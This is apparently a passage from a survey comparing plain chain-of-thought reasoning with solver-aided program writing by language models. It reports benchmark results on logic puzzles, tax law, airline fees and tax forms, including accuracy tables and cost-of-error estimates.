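LoGiPT, from Jiazhan Feng and colleagues (2024), relies on training instead of prompts. The researchers recorded the steps that a symbolic solver takes on many problems and trained language models to write out the same steps. They reported that the trained models were more accurate on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA than GPT-4 with worked examples and than systems that call a solver. An organisation that rents a model through a company's interface may not be able to train it this way.

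Nguyen and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither training nor several rounds of prompting. Their *Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought* numbers the sentences of the problem as rules and shows the model a few examples in a simple notation. `KB`, short for knowledge base, is a running list of what the model knows so far, and `F` stands for applying a rule to items on that list. For the baggage case, with the question of whether the fee is $140, the model might write:

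```
# KB = {gold member, Basic fare, 52.9 pounds}
=> F(KB(Basic fare), Rule3) => no free bag
# KB = {gold member, Basic fare, 52.9 pounds, no free bag}
=> F(KB(no free bag), Rule1) => $40
=> F(KB(52.9 pounds), Rule4) => $100
# KB = {gold member, Basic fare, 52.9 pounds, no free bag, $40, $100}
=> Validate(Question = the fee is $140, KB($40, $100)) = True
```

No software runs these lines. `F` is only a label, and the model could write a wrong conclusion after it. But the format requires the model to name the rule and the facts behind every step, and the list keeps earlier conclusions in view. The table compares plain chain of thought with the new method:

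| | ProofWriter | FOLIO | PrOntoQA | Putting objects in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% → 69% | 57% → 56% | 74% → 89% | 58% → 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% → 79% | 67% → 66% | 96% → 97% | 73% → 77% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% → 77% | 74% → 65% | 97% → 98% | 82% → 86% |
| GPT-4 | 67% → 77% | 68% → 75% | 91% → 100% | 73% → 86% |

The gains were largest on ProofWriter, where the rules are artificial and outside knowledge does not help. With plain chain of thought, the model often invented rules, ignored one of a rule's conditions or reasoned in circles. The running list helps prevent circular reasoning, much as tabling does in Prolog, because the model does not add a conclusion it already has. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the list from the examples, accuracy fell.

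On FOLIO, the notation did not help the three smaller models, and Qwen3 14B lost nine points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to problems like the Djokovic one, where plain chain of thought benefits from facts missing from the text and the stricter format does not use them. GPT-4 appears to gain seven points, but the gain may not be real. Its chain-of-thought score comes from an earlier paper by other researchers and is well below the score that Olausson and colleagues measured on a cleaned version of FOLIO.

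## Results on logic problems

GPT-4's chain-of-thought score on FOLIO differs between papers, so a fair comparison has to run chain of thought and solvers under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues (2026) did this by allowing each design one attempt per problem.

### One attempt per problem

For chain of thought, the model received the problem with an instruction to think step by step and replied once. For translate-and-solve, it received three worked examples and wrote the problem in first-order logic. Fixed software converted the formulas into the solver's input language, and the solver ran once. The model could not repair a faulty program or vote over several translations. Repair and voting can help either method, so a comparison that uses them only with the solver overstates the solver's contribution.

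The study used problems from three existing sets: 600 from ProofWriter (solved with SWI-Prolog), 500 from PrOntoQA (solved with Z3) and 300 puzzles about ordering objects from LogicalDeduction (solved with a Python constraint solver).

The *execution rate* is the share of programs that the solver accepts and runs. *Execution accuracy* is the share of those programs that give the correct answer. *Overall accuracy* covers all the problems, and the researchers picked an answer at random when a program failed to run. For example, if 90% of programs run and 95% of those are right, overall accuracy is 85.5% plus about 3 points from guessing on the other 10%, assuming three possible answers.

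### The shrinking gain on standard benchmarks

Each cell shows accuracy with chain of thought, then with a solver, averaged over three runs:

| | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% → 98.7% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.7% | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96.9% → 98.6% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.3% | +0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% → 98.7% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.6% | −0.13 |
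| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% → 98.7% | 100% → 100% | 99.7% → 98.7% | −0.25 |

No model gained as much as one point on average, and two lost slightly. An anonymous reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper objected that PrOntoQA, where no model could improve on its score of 100%, pulls the averages towards zero. Without PrOntoQA, every average would still be below one point.

Earlier systems had reported much larger gains over chain of thought, in percentage points:

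| | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM with GPT-4 (2023) | +11.55 | +12.38 |
| LINC with GPT-4 (2023) | +26.0 | not reported |
| CLOVER with GPT-4o (2024) | +18.7 | +5.3 |

The main reason for the change is that models got better at reasoning in English. In Logic-LM's tests, GPT-4 scored about 68% on ProofWriter with chain of thought, so a solver could add up to 32 points. With GPT-5, a solver could add less than two points. Two of the older systems also had help that their chain-of-thought baselines lacked, since Logic-LM revised its programs and CLOVER checked its formulas.

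Differences of a point or two on these sets mean little. In an earlier version of the study, Wang and Seggoju reported average gains of 1.00 to 1.78 points for three of the models. On LogicalDeduction, the solver was level or ahead for all four models in that version but is behind for all four in the revised one.

### Longer chains of reasoning

ProofWriter and PrOntoQA problems need at most five steps of reasoning. To test longer reasoning, Wang and colleagues generated problems by building a proof in logic and having a language model put it into English. They measured depth as the smallest number of intermediate steps that leads to the answer.

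In one of the deepest problems, the task is to decide whether it is true that a baker named Mason does not make unfrosted cakes. Mason does not run a popular shop, so he has not gained a reputation and therefore does not create authentic desserts. This means he cannot both make unfrosted cakes and use quality ingredients. Showing that he does use quality ingredients takes about a dozen more steps, involving facts about his oven, his toppings and his lack of customers. The baggage case needs about five steps in all.

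| Reasoning steps | 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–9 | 10–13 | 14–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.3% | 90.0% | 78.7% | 66.7% | 59.3% |
| With a solver | 96.0% | 90.7% | 84.0% | 75.0% | 73.7% |
| Solver's lead, in points | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 14.3 |

At the deepest level, the solver system kept 76.7% of its accuracy at the shallowest level, while chain of thought kept 62.2%. Each level has 300 problems, so the solver system's lead was 16 problems at 6–9 steps and 43 at 14–17 steps.

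The solver system also became less accurate as proofs got deeper. Z3 handles long proofs as reliably as short ones, so the loss came from translation, where a longer text gives the model more predicates to keep consistent. Mason's problem, for example, mentions both "measures precisely" and "measures ingredients", and a model that merged them into one predicate would make the premises contradict each other.

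Both designs did worse on problems whose answer was True or False than on those whose answer was Uncertain. At 14–17 steps, chain of thought got 94% of the Uncertain problems right, 43% of the True ones and 29% of the False ones. The solver system got 98%, 58% and 56%. A model that loses track of a long proof probably concludes that nothing follows. One mismatched predicate in a program also leads to an answer of Uncertain, as in LINC.

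Wang and colleagues had four language models classify 169 of GPT-5's wrong chain-of-thought answers. The models attributed 76% to faulty reasoning, such as a misread premise or an invalid inference, 18% to invented facts, and 6% to empty or incoherent replies. Invented facts made up about half of the errors on problems with 1–2 steps but only 5% on those with 14–17.

### More rules, facts and negations

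The researchers then pooled all 4,500 generated problems and sorted them by size. The table compares the fifth with the fewest rules, facts or negations to the fifth with the most:

| | Chain of thought | With a solver | Solver's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (0–6 → 12–31) | 89.0% → 65.1% | 90.9% → 75.7% | 1.9 → 10.6 |
| Facts (3–24 → 45–107) | 88.8% → 68.7% | 90.7% → 78.1% | 2.0 → 9.5 |
| Negations (0–2 → 5–16) | 84.9% → 78.9% | 87.0% → 86.3% | 2.1 → 7.4 |

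Problems with more rules also tend to need more steps, so it is unclear from these figures which of the two lowers accuracy. In a controlled test on problems of 6–9 steps, adding valid but irrelevant facts and rules lowered the accuracy of chain of thought from 83% to 77% and that of the solver system from 86.7% to 83.7%. Adding copies of existing facts and rules with other people's names substituted had no consistent effect on either.

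### Does the study's design favour the solver?

The solver prompts included three worked examples, while the chain-of-thought prompts had none. When Wang and colleagues added examples to the chain-of-thought prompts on the three standard sets, scores changed by at most one point. For GPT-5 on ProofWriter, this put chain of thought ahead of the solver (99.6% against 98.7%). They did not report the same check on the deep problems, where chain-of-thought scores had far more room to improve.

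When a program fails to run, the solver system guesses at random, and some of those guesses are correct. They probably added little to its score at the deepest level. The system got 98% of the Uncertain problems there right, and a guess is right only a third of the time, so almost all of those programs must have run. If programs for the True and False problems failed as rarely, guessing added less than a percentage point.

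The researchers also discarded any generated problem if a language model reading the English gave a different answer from the solver. This removed badly worded problems, but also well-worded ones that the model got wrong. The remaining problems should be easier for a model reasoning in English, so the filter probably reduced the solver's lead.

The problems favour the solver because each one began as formulas built from four rule patterns, and a translator only has to recover those formulas. Wang and colleagues therefore call the solver's lead an upper bound. Elsewhere they call their results conservative, because a real system could also repair its programs. Both points are fair, but the first implies that the results may overstate the solver's advantage and the second that they may understate it.

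The study does not clearly identify the model behind the depth results. Its appendix attributes the chain-of-thought errors to GPT-5 and lists 15 at 1–2 steps and 34 at 3–5 steps. These are close to the 14 and 30 implied by the published accuracies, so GPT-5 very likely produced the chain-of-thought scores. It may also have written the translations, but the paper doesn't say so. The lead at depth is therefore evidence about one 2025 model, or perhaps two, rather than about language models in general.

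### Model size

Translating a problem into formulas is easier than solving it, so a small model with a solver might match a large one. Wang and colleagues tested this with openly available models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Models below about 4 billion often wrote formulas that the solver rejected. Qwen3 4B had an execution accuracy above 90% on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, and Qwen3 32B roughly matched GPT-5.

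DeepSeek-R1 was an exception. Its 1.5- and 8-billion-parameter versions had execution rates close to zero because they tried to solve the problems in ordinary language instead of translating them as instructed. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because training rewarded correct answers much more than following instructions.

Overall accuracy, which includes the failed programs, is less flattering to the solver:

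| | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 90.2% → 95.0% | 95.6% → 97.6% | 86.3% → 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.5% → 88.8% | 98.8% → 89.6% | 89.0% → 80.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 98.8% → 45.0% | 99.6% → 59.0% | 98.0% → 74.0% |

GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, reasoned almost perfectly in English but translated problems into formulas so badly that its ProofWriter score with a solver was only 12 points above guessing. Whether a solver helps a smaller model depends on how well that model writes formulas, which its size doesn't reliably predict.

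### Longer proofs in 2026

Newer models can follow longer arguments before they fail, but a gap between extended reasoning and writing logic programs remains on long problems. There is almost no gap on problems of two to five steps. In *PrologMCP*, Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all 400 such problems with either method, using Prolog for the programs.

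The same researchers then picked problems that depend on an unusual reading of "not". Here, a condition such as "if Bob is not tired" is checked only against the facts stated at the start, even if another rule later makes Bob tired. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and OpenAI's o4-mini 94% when reasoning in English. With Prolog, Claude scored 100% and GPT-4.1 99%. The researchers chose these problems to expose a known weakness of reasoning in English, so the five-point gap is weak evidence about ordinary problems.

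Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested models on much deeper proofs. They gave eight models Prolog programs and asked whether a query was provable, without letting them run a solver. Half the queries were provable, so guessing scores 50%. Depth is the length of the proof's longest branch, and because proofs have many branches, a proof of depth 10 can take far more than ten steps.

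Most models were close to guessing beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12 and was near 50% at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and fell to 67% at depth 20. Several models increasingly answered that the query was unprovable, much like the Uncertain answers in Wang and colleagues' study. SWI-Prolog solved even the largest programs in half a second.

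That comparison shows the most a solver could gain, because the problems were already in Prolog and needed no translation. The models could also write at most 64,000 tokens (82,000 for the Qwen models), and a higher limit might have improved their results.

Some of the drop in accuracy came from program length. The typical program at depth 22 was 62,000 tokens long. To separate the effect of length from that of depth, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs of roughly 2,600 tokens. Accuracy was 86% when the answer was a stated fact and 68% at depth 10. In very short programs, the same models had found stated facts 99% of the time.

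### Larger puzzles in 2026

Logic grid puzzles get harder as the grid grows, because every clue has to fit with all the others. In a typical puzzle, several houses each have one owner, one pet and one car, and the clues fix who has what. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, compared a model alone, Logic-LM, and their own system, in which the model adds each clue by calling a ready-made function such as "directly left of". A solver then looks for the arrangement that satisfies every clue. The table shows the share of puzzles solved by Qwen3 30B (the instruct version), by number of possible ways to fill the grid:

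| Possible grids | Model alone | Logic-LM | Ready-made clue functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10³ | 99.4% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 95.7% | 87.1% | 95.0% |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 55.0% | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁸ | 6.5% | 66.0% | 85.5% |
| 10¹⁸ to 10³⁰ | 0.8% | 11.5% | 48.8% |
| 10³⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | 0% | 2.0% | 36.3% |

The model alone was slightly better on the smallest puzzles and almost useless on the largest. Logic-LM also did very badly on the two largest sizes, where the model had to write long programs without a mistake. With the ready-made functions, the model had less to write.

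The drop for the model alone is partly due to the test's cap on reply length, which was 4,096 tokens for the first four sizes and about 30,000 for the last two. OpenAI's o3-mini, a strong reasoning model from early 2025, solved 91.7% of the puzzles in the first four sizes without a solver when set to reason at length. It headed the public leaderboard in June 2026. The best system that Skaisgiris and colleagues tested combined a solver with Devstral Small 2, a small model with 24 billion parameters, and solved 97.9% on those sizes.

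Using a solver does not help every small model. *SymStep* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku solved none of 14 grid puzzles by chain of thought, and none by writing a Z3 program in one go.

Reasoning models without a solver still fail on many puzzles that need a lot of search. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on ten kinds of puzzle, with five puzzles of each kind at each difficulty level. GPT-5 solved all 50 trivial puzzles, 38 of the easy ones, 33 of the normal ones and 4 of the hard ones. On some kinds, it also wrote much less for the hard puzzles than for easier ones. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), the best model solved 27% of the puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved many more at its highest reasoning setting than with reasoning turned off, but 35% of requests at the highest setting failed before returning any answer.

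The limit is rising quickly, however. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) tested models on very hard Sudokus in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of 50 puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44%. Several failures were replies that reached the length limit or ended in a technical error. Conventional solvers handle Sudokus of this size easily, and the puzzle needs almost no translation into a form a solver can use.

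### Finding the best answer

For recent models, the gap is widest on problems that ask for the best of many valid solutions. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which six jobs share a machine. Some jobs must come before others, and each has a preferred deadline. Reasoning on its own, GPT-5.5 scheduled job 1 before job 2, which the rules forbid. When it wrote a program for a solver instead, the schedule broke no rules and missed only job 1's deadline, which no schedule could meet.

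The researchers tried 100 problems of each of three types. An answer counted only if it obeyed every rule and no better one existed:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro: chain of thought → solver | GPT-5.5: chain of thought → solver |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group of unconnected points in a network | 4% → 56% | 2% → 51% |
| Scheduling | 1% → 59% | 0% → 56% |
| Cheapest collection of sets that covers every item | 36% → 87% | 33% → 82% |

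The models that used the solver had more help in this comparison, since they planned their programs first and could fix code that crashed up to five times. But models that wrote ordinary Python without a solver scored only 9% to 14% on the first two types of problem, so most of the gain came from the solver.

Errors in translating the problems into programs again limited accuracy. On the network problems, GPT-5.5's programs were right 96% of the time when the task had no preferences and 8% with the hardest kind of preference. Orvalho and colleagues also tried letting one model write the program from another model's plan, which helped in some cases and made others worse.

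## Results on tax law, airline fees and other written rules

Tax codes and company policies take more work to turn into programs than logic puzzles do, because they are much longer and their provisions refer to one another. In tests on such rules, using a solver has mattered less than who wrote the rule program and how objective the rules were.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, got 48 of 100 tax cases right when it reasoned from the text of the law, and 39 when it wrote the law and the facts as a new Prolog program for each case. It got 87 right when people had already encoded the law in Prolog and it only had to supply the facts. SWI-Prolog ran the programs in both Prolog tests, so the difference between 39 and 87 was not due to the solver.

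### Who encodes the tax code

These figures come from Jurayj and colleagues, who used the tax dataset that Holzenberger and colleagues built in 2020. Each case describes a person's circumstances and asks how much tax they owe, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches to the nearest dollar. For the tests with hand-encoded law, a smaller model picked the five most similar of the other 99 cases, and the prompt included people's Prolog translations of those five. Each cell shows the number of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

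| | Reasons from the text | Writes rules and facts | Writes facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |

When the models had to write the rules themselves, only o3 got more cases right than when it answered directly from the text. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 74 to 38 because more than half of its programs gave no usable answer. But every model in the table gave fewer wrong answers with Prolog, since many cases it would have got wrong became abstentions.

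Hand-encoded rules helped most when the model was weak at applying the law itself. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, got 9 cases right from the text, 1 with rules it wrote itself and 70 with the hand-encoded rules. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, getting only 40 right with them, while DeepSeek-V3, the model its developers trained it from, got 78. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason at length may teach it to work through the steps Prolog would perform, when the task only requires copying facts into a set format.

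The results in the last column took much more human work than the others, because people had to encode nine sections of the tax code and a collection of sample cases. Jurayj and colleagues caution that the results are therefore not directly comparable. The sample cases may also have improved the results, separately from the encoded law.

### What a wrong tax figure costs

A tax answer that is wrong by $10 and one that is wrong by $30,000 count the same in an accuracy score. Jurayj and colleagues therefore estimated what each system's mistakes would cost a firm that filed people's taxes and paid for its own errors:

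| The system's answer | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|
| Too high | The whole overpayment |
| Too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the correct tax | 20% of the shortfall, the US penalty for a substantial understatement |
| Too low by a smaller amount | $0 |
| None | $270, the average cost of filing a US tax return |

The average over all cases is the *break-even price*, the least the firm could charge without losing money. It leaves out the cost of running the model, which was under $1 per question. As a formula, with *N* cases, it is:

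```
break-even price = (cost of case 1 + cost of case 2 + ... + cost of case N) / N
```

Consider a widow named Alice, whose case is in the dataset. In 2017 she had an income of $236,422 and paid six farm workers $5,012 each, and she owes $68,844. Ten percent of that is $6,884, so a shortfall draws a penalty only if it is larger than $6,884. Here is what four different failures would cost:

| Failure | Answer | Cost |
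|---|---|---|
| Omits the 6% employer tax on the workers' wages | $67,040 | $0 |
| Reads her income as $136,422 | $33,524 | $7,064 |
| Omits $10,000 of deductions | $72,444 | $3,600 |
| Abstains | None | $270 |

With hand-encoded law, GPT-4.1 got 87 cases right and GPT-5 got 86, but their break-even prices were $247.99 and $15.78. The formula traces this gap to the cost of their wrong answers. Each model abstained five times, which adds $13.50 to its average. The rest of GPT-5's price is $2.28 per case, so its nine wrong answers cost $228 in total, while GPT-4.1's eight cost about $23,450. The margin of error on GPT-4.1's price was $342, larger than the price, which suggests that one or a few very expensive mistakes account for nearly all of it.

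Having GPT-4.1 write two programs per case, and answering only if they agreed, caught those mistakes. The system got 81 cases right and 5 wrong and abstained 14 times. The price fell to $40.08, of which $37.80 was for abstentions. The same check raised GPT-5's price to $29.28 because it added five abstentions and there were no expensive mistakes to remove. In their discussion, Jurayj and colleagues attribute the $15.78 price to a system that compares two answers, but their results table lists it for a single GPT-5 program.

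A system can also get most cases right and still cost more than one that refuses every case. GPT-5 reasoning from the text got 76 right but cost $299.11 per case, compared with $270 for refusing. o3 reasoning from the text cost $6,431.84 per case. Comparing answers can lower the cost even without a solver. DeepSeek-R1's lowest cost, $94.20 per case, came from accepting an answer only when two rounds of reasoning in English agreed.

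The formula is rough because it assumes that the tax office catches every large understatement and never refunds an overpayment, and it assigns no cost to small understatements. A firm that expected refunds would worry less about answers that are too high.

### More models and changed tax figures

The advantage of hand-encoded law over reasoning from the text depends on the kind of question. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, ran 12 models on the same dataset, including its 276 yes/no questions, such as whether a certain subsection applies to a person. The table shows accuracy when a model reasoned from the text, then when it wrote facts for a Prolog program with hand-encoded law:

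| | Tax amounts | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% → 87.5% | 94.9% → 86.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3% → 83.3% | 93.8% → 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8% → 83.3% | 93.0% → 84.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% → 82.3% | 83.5% → 82.0% |

All 12 models scored higher on amounts with Prolog and higher on yes/no questions when they reasoned from the text. Hand-encoded law also made the models' scores on amounts much more similar. These scores ranged from 8% to 82% when the models reasoned from the text, and from 72% to 88% with Prolog.

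Prolog did worse on the yes/no questions mainly because of those that needed no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependent. On these, models scored 83% to 92% from the text and 76% to 81% with Prolog. The solver had little arithmetic to do, and the translation into Prolog could still introduce errors.

Some of the models may have seen the dataset in training. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested this by asking models to pick the original wording of a tax case from a list of paraphrases. After an adjustment for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 91% and GPT-4o about 27%. The researchers then changed the numbers in the law, in the cases, or in both, and made the same changes to the Prolog versions. The table shows accuracy on yes/no questions that need a calculation, before and after they changed both:

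| | Reasons from the text | Prolog with hand-encoded law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% → 73% | 95% → 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 75% | 98% → 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 82% | 96% → 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% → 84% | 94% → 84% |

A drop like GPT-5's would matter in practice because tax thresholds change often, and a model that partly remembers the old figures may apply them. The drop may also have come partly from the new false claims, which gave amounts only 1% to 5% away from the correct ones and so may have been harder to reject than the original false claims. The answer key also came from the same hand-encoded program that the Prolog system used, so a model that follows the law's wording correctly is marked wrong wherever the program departs from it.

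The Prolog systems' scores on tax amounts also varied when the numbers changed. o4-mini's score fell from 85% to 70% with Prolog, and from 59% to 43% when it worked from the text.

### A new program for every case

Without a hand-encoded version of the law, a model has to write the rules as well as the facts. DeonticBench, which Dou and colleagues released in April 2026, tests this on 6,232 tasks in five sets: tax amounts, yes/no questions about tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. They reported results on the hardest 28 to 80 tasks in each set.

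The models either answered from the text, wrote a Prolog program without examples, or wrote one after seeing one or two worked examples. The table gives the scores in that order. The score is the percentage correct for the two sets with dollar amounts and *macro F1* for the others, which averages how well a system does on each of the two possible answers. A perfect system scores 100, and random guessing scores about 50 when the two answers are equally common.

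| | Tax amounts | Airline fees | Tax, yes/no | Immigration appeals | Housing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16 / 44 / 33 | 28 / 40 / 52 | 54 / 20 / 29 | 72 / 66 / 61 | 18 / 41 / 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 / 28 / 17 | 30 / 3 / 78 | 26 / 16 / 24 | 58 / 52 / 38 | 17 / 33 / 41 |
| o3 | 34 / 44 / 15 | 38 / 19 / 91 | 60 / 32 / 30 | 53 / 49 / 49 | 21 / 40 / 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 / 22 / 22 | 6 / 6 / 86 | 70 / 44 / 29 | 7 / 63 / 63 | 32 / 45 / 43 |

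The best design varied by set. For the three OpenAI models, it was a program without examples on tax amounts, a program with examples on airline fees and housing law, and plain text on the other two sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with plain text on tax amounts and much worse with plain text on immigration appeals. Its score of 7 there is so far below guessing that the cause may be something other than legal judgement, such as replies in a format the scoring software could not read, which count as errors.

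Many of the gaps are smaller than the margins of error. On immigration appeals, GPT-5.1 scored 72 (plausible range 55 to 88), and 66 with a program (48 to 84).

The largest gains came from worked examples on airline fees, probably because the model can copy rules from them. Every airline problem uses the same American Airlines policy, so an example program already contains fee rules that the next case needs. Tax problems also share one statute, but the average tax program is about 950 tokens long and the statute about 6,100. Each program therefore encodes only what its own case requires, and an example may cover sections that the next case doesn't need.

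Dou and colleagues also chose the hard tasks in a way that puts programs at a disadvantage. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two Prolog programs for every task, and a task became a candidate if any of the six programs failed. Human reviewers then removed the unclear tasks. Dou and colleagues did not select tasks based on whether models failed when reasoning from the text, so the results probably understate how well programs would do across the full benchmark.

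Dou and colleagues found that errors differed by subject in the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 all failed on every attempt at writing a program. In housing law, over 90% of the errors involved the wrong rule, such as applying the wrong statute. On tax amounts, the most common error was a wrong fact, such as an incorrect filing status. On airline fees, at least three quarters of the errors were numerical, a category that includes choosing the wrong bags for the free allowance.

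### Searching the statute as a file

A model that can't write a whole statute as a program may still do better if it doesn't have to take in the statute all at once. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, a follow-up from June, placed the statute in a file and gave the models a command line. A model could search the file for a term, read a few lines, follow a cross-reference and run Python for calculations. Software known as a *harness* passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. The table compares accuracy with the statute in the prompt and with Terminus-KIRA, one of the harnesses, on the same hard tasks:

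| | Tax amounts | Airline fees |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% → 60% | 3% → 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% → 69% | 86% → 89% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 53% → 77% | 19% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 37% → 20% | 15% → 5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 34% → 11% | 14% → 1% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that searching helps strong models and hurts weaker ones. The results for Qwen3.5 397B, an openly available model, partly contradict this, since it had the highest tax score in the table but failed every airline problem. Time limits explain some of the losses, as the open models ran out of their ten minutes in about 25% of trials with this harness, compared with under 2% for the commercial models. Scores also depend on the harness. Qwen3-Coder 480B fell from 25% to 14% on tax amounts with Terminus-KIRA but rose to 34% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

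It is also unclear how much of GPT-5.2's gain came from searching, because the harness let it run Python. With the statute in the prompt, it had little help with arithmetic, since the researchers had turned off its extended reasoning. The scores for plain text vary widely between the group's two papers. GPT-5.1 got 16% of the hard tax amounts right in April's results and 54% in June's. On airline fees, it got 28% in April and 86% in June.

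### One program for a whole policy

A company could have a strong model encode its policy once and then use that program for every customer. Nair and colleagues, at IBM, did this for three sets of rules from RuleArena (airline fees, income tax and basketball transactions) and for a human resources policy. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one Clingo program per set, along with a list of the facts it needed. Four openly available models then filled in the facts for each case. The table compares their accuracy when they answered from the policy text, without a worked example, with their accuracy when they supplied facts to the program:

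| | Airline | Tax | Basketball | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38% → 100% | 7% → 31% | 25% → 48% | 95% → 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1% → 94% | 2% → 31% | 39% → 50% | 96% → 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% → 97% | 0% → 31% | 27% → 49% | 96% → 97% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% → 61% | 0% → 31% | 32% → 36% | 96% → 93% |

The fixed program also helped when the researchers reworded the questions. Rewording the airline questions lowered GPT-OSS's score by 11 points when it answered from the text and by 2 points with the program. On the reworded tax questions, the models got essentially none right from the text and 24% to 29% right with the program.

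The gaps exaggerate the value of a program, because the models that answered from the text wrote only a few dozen tokens per reply, too few to work out a tax return. When Xiao and Cai let GPT-6 Luna reason in English, it matched 80% of the same tax answers, compared with 31% for the program.

The program itself probably limits the tax score. All four models scored exactly 58% on the easiest tax problems, 28% on the middle level and 7% on the hardest. A model with 8 billion parameters and one with 120 billion would be unlikely to make the same number of extraction errors at every level. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their programs have gaps. The mistake that Xiao and Cai found in the benchmark's answer key affects only 27 of the 300 answers, so it can't explain most of the failures.

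The near-perfect airline score also depended on Nair and colleagues telling Clingo to pick the cheapest option when the program allowed more than one fee. This happened in 94 of the 300 cases, because the policy does not specify which bags get the free allowance. The benchmark also expects the cheapest option.

With the airline program in place, the remaining errors came from extraction. Granite recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as domestic, and the program returned $2,249 instead of $2,314. On a tax problem, Granite copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, and the final figure was off by $1,956.

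Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, took the same approach to actual US tax forms and tested newer models. Software first listed every line of each form. A model then wrote a function for each line, following the official instructions, and the result was a program of more than 10,000 lines. The researchers ran it on returns with known figures. When a line came out wrong, the model rewrote that line's function. They then froze the program and tried it on separate returns that accountants had prepared. A return counted as correct only if every line they checked was right:

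| | Answers directly | Answers with web search | Program, one attempt | Program, model debugs it freely | Program, repair line by line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | – | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

Strong models can now write a tax program that does much better than they do when working out each return themselves. Testing and repairing the program greatly helped every model except GPT-6. The repair method that Han and colleagues proposed greatly improved GPT-5.5's results, but the Claude models and Kimi K3 did better when they debugged the program in their own way.

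Small gaps in this table mean little because the test used so few returns. Judging by the percentages, the models seem to have answered about 50 returns directly and the programs seem to have been tested on about 40, although Han and colleagues describe a set of 51. The returns came with the taxpayer's figures ready for the program to use, so the test did not measure how well a model extracts facts from a description like Alice's.

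GPT-5.5's repaired program got only 35% of returns for the 2024 tax year right, mainly because it miscalculated line 35a, the amount of the refund. This one error made every return with a refund wrong.

A perfect score still left part of the program untested. For 2025, the returns used for repair covered only 44% of the program's branches (the alternative paths it can take), and the returns in the final test covered 73%. To look for hidden errors, the researchers compared 50 functions by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference version. They had an AI agent prove each pair equivalent or find an input on which the two differed. It proved 43 pairs equivalent. Six of the other seven differed because of errors by Claude, and the seventh because of an error in the reference, which used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers where the instructions give $200,000.

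### Guidance for encoding an insurance contract

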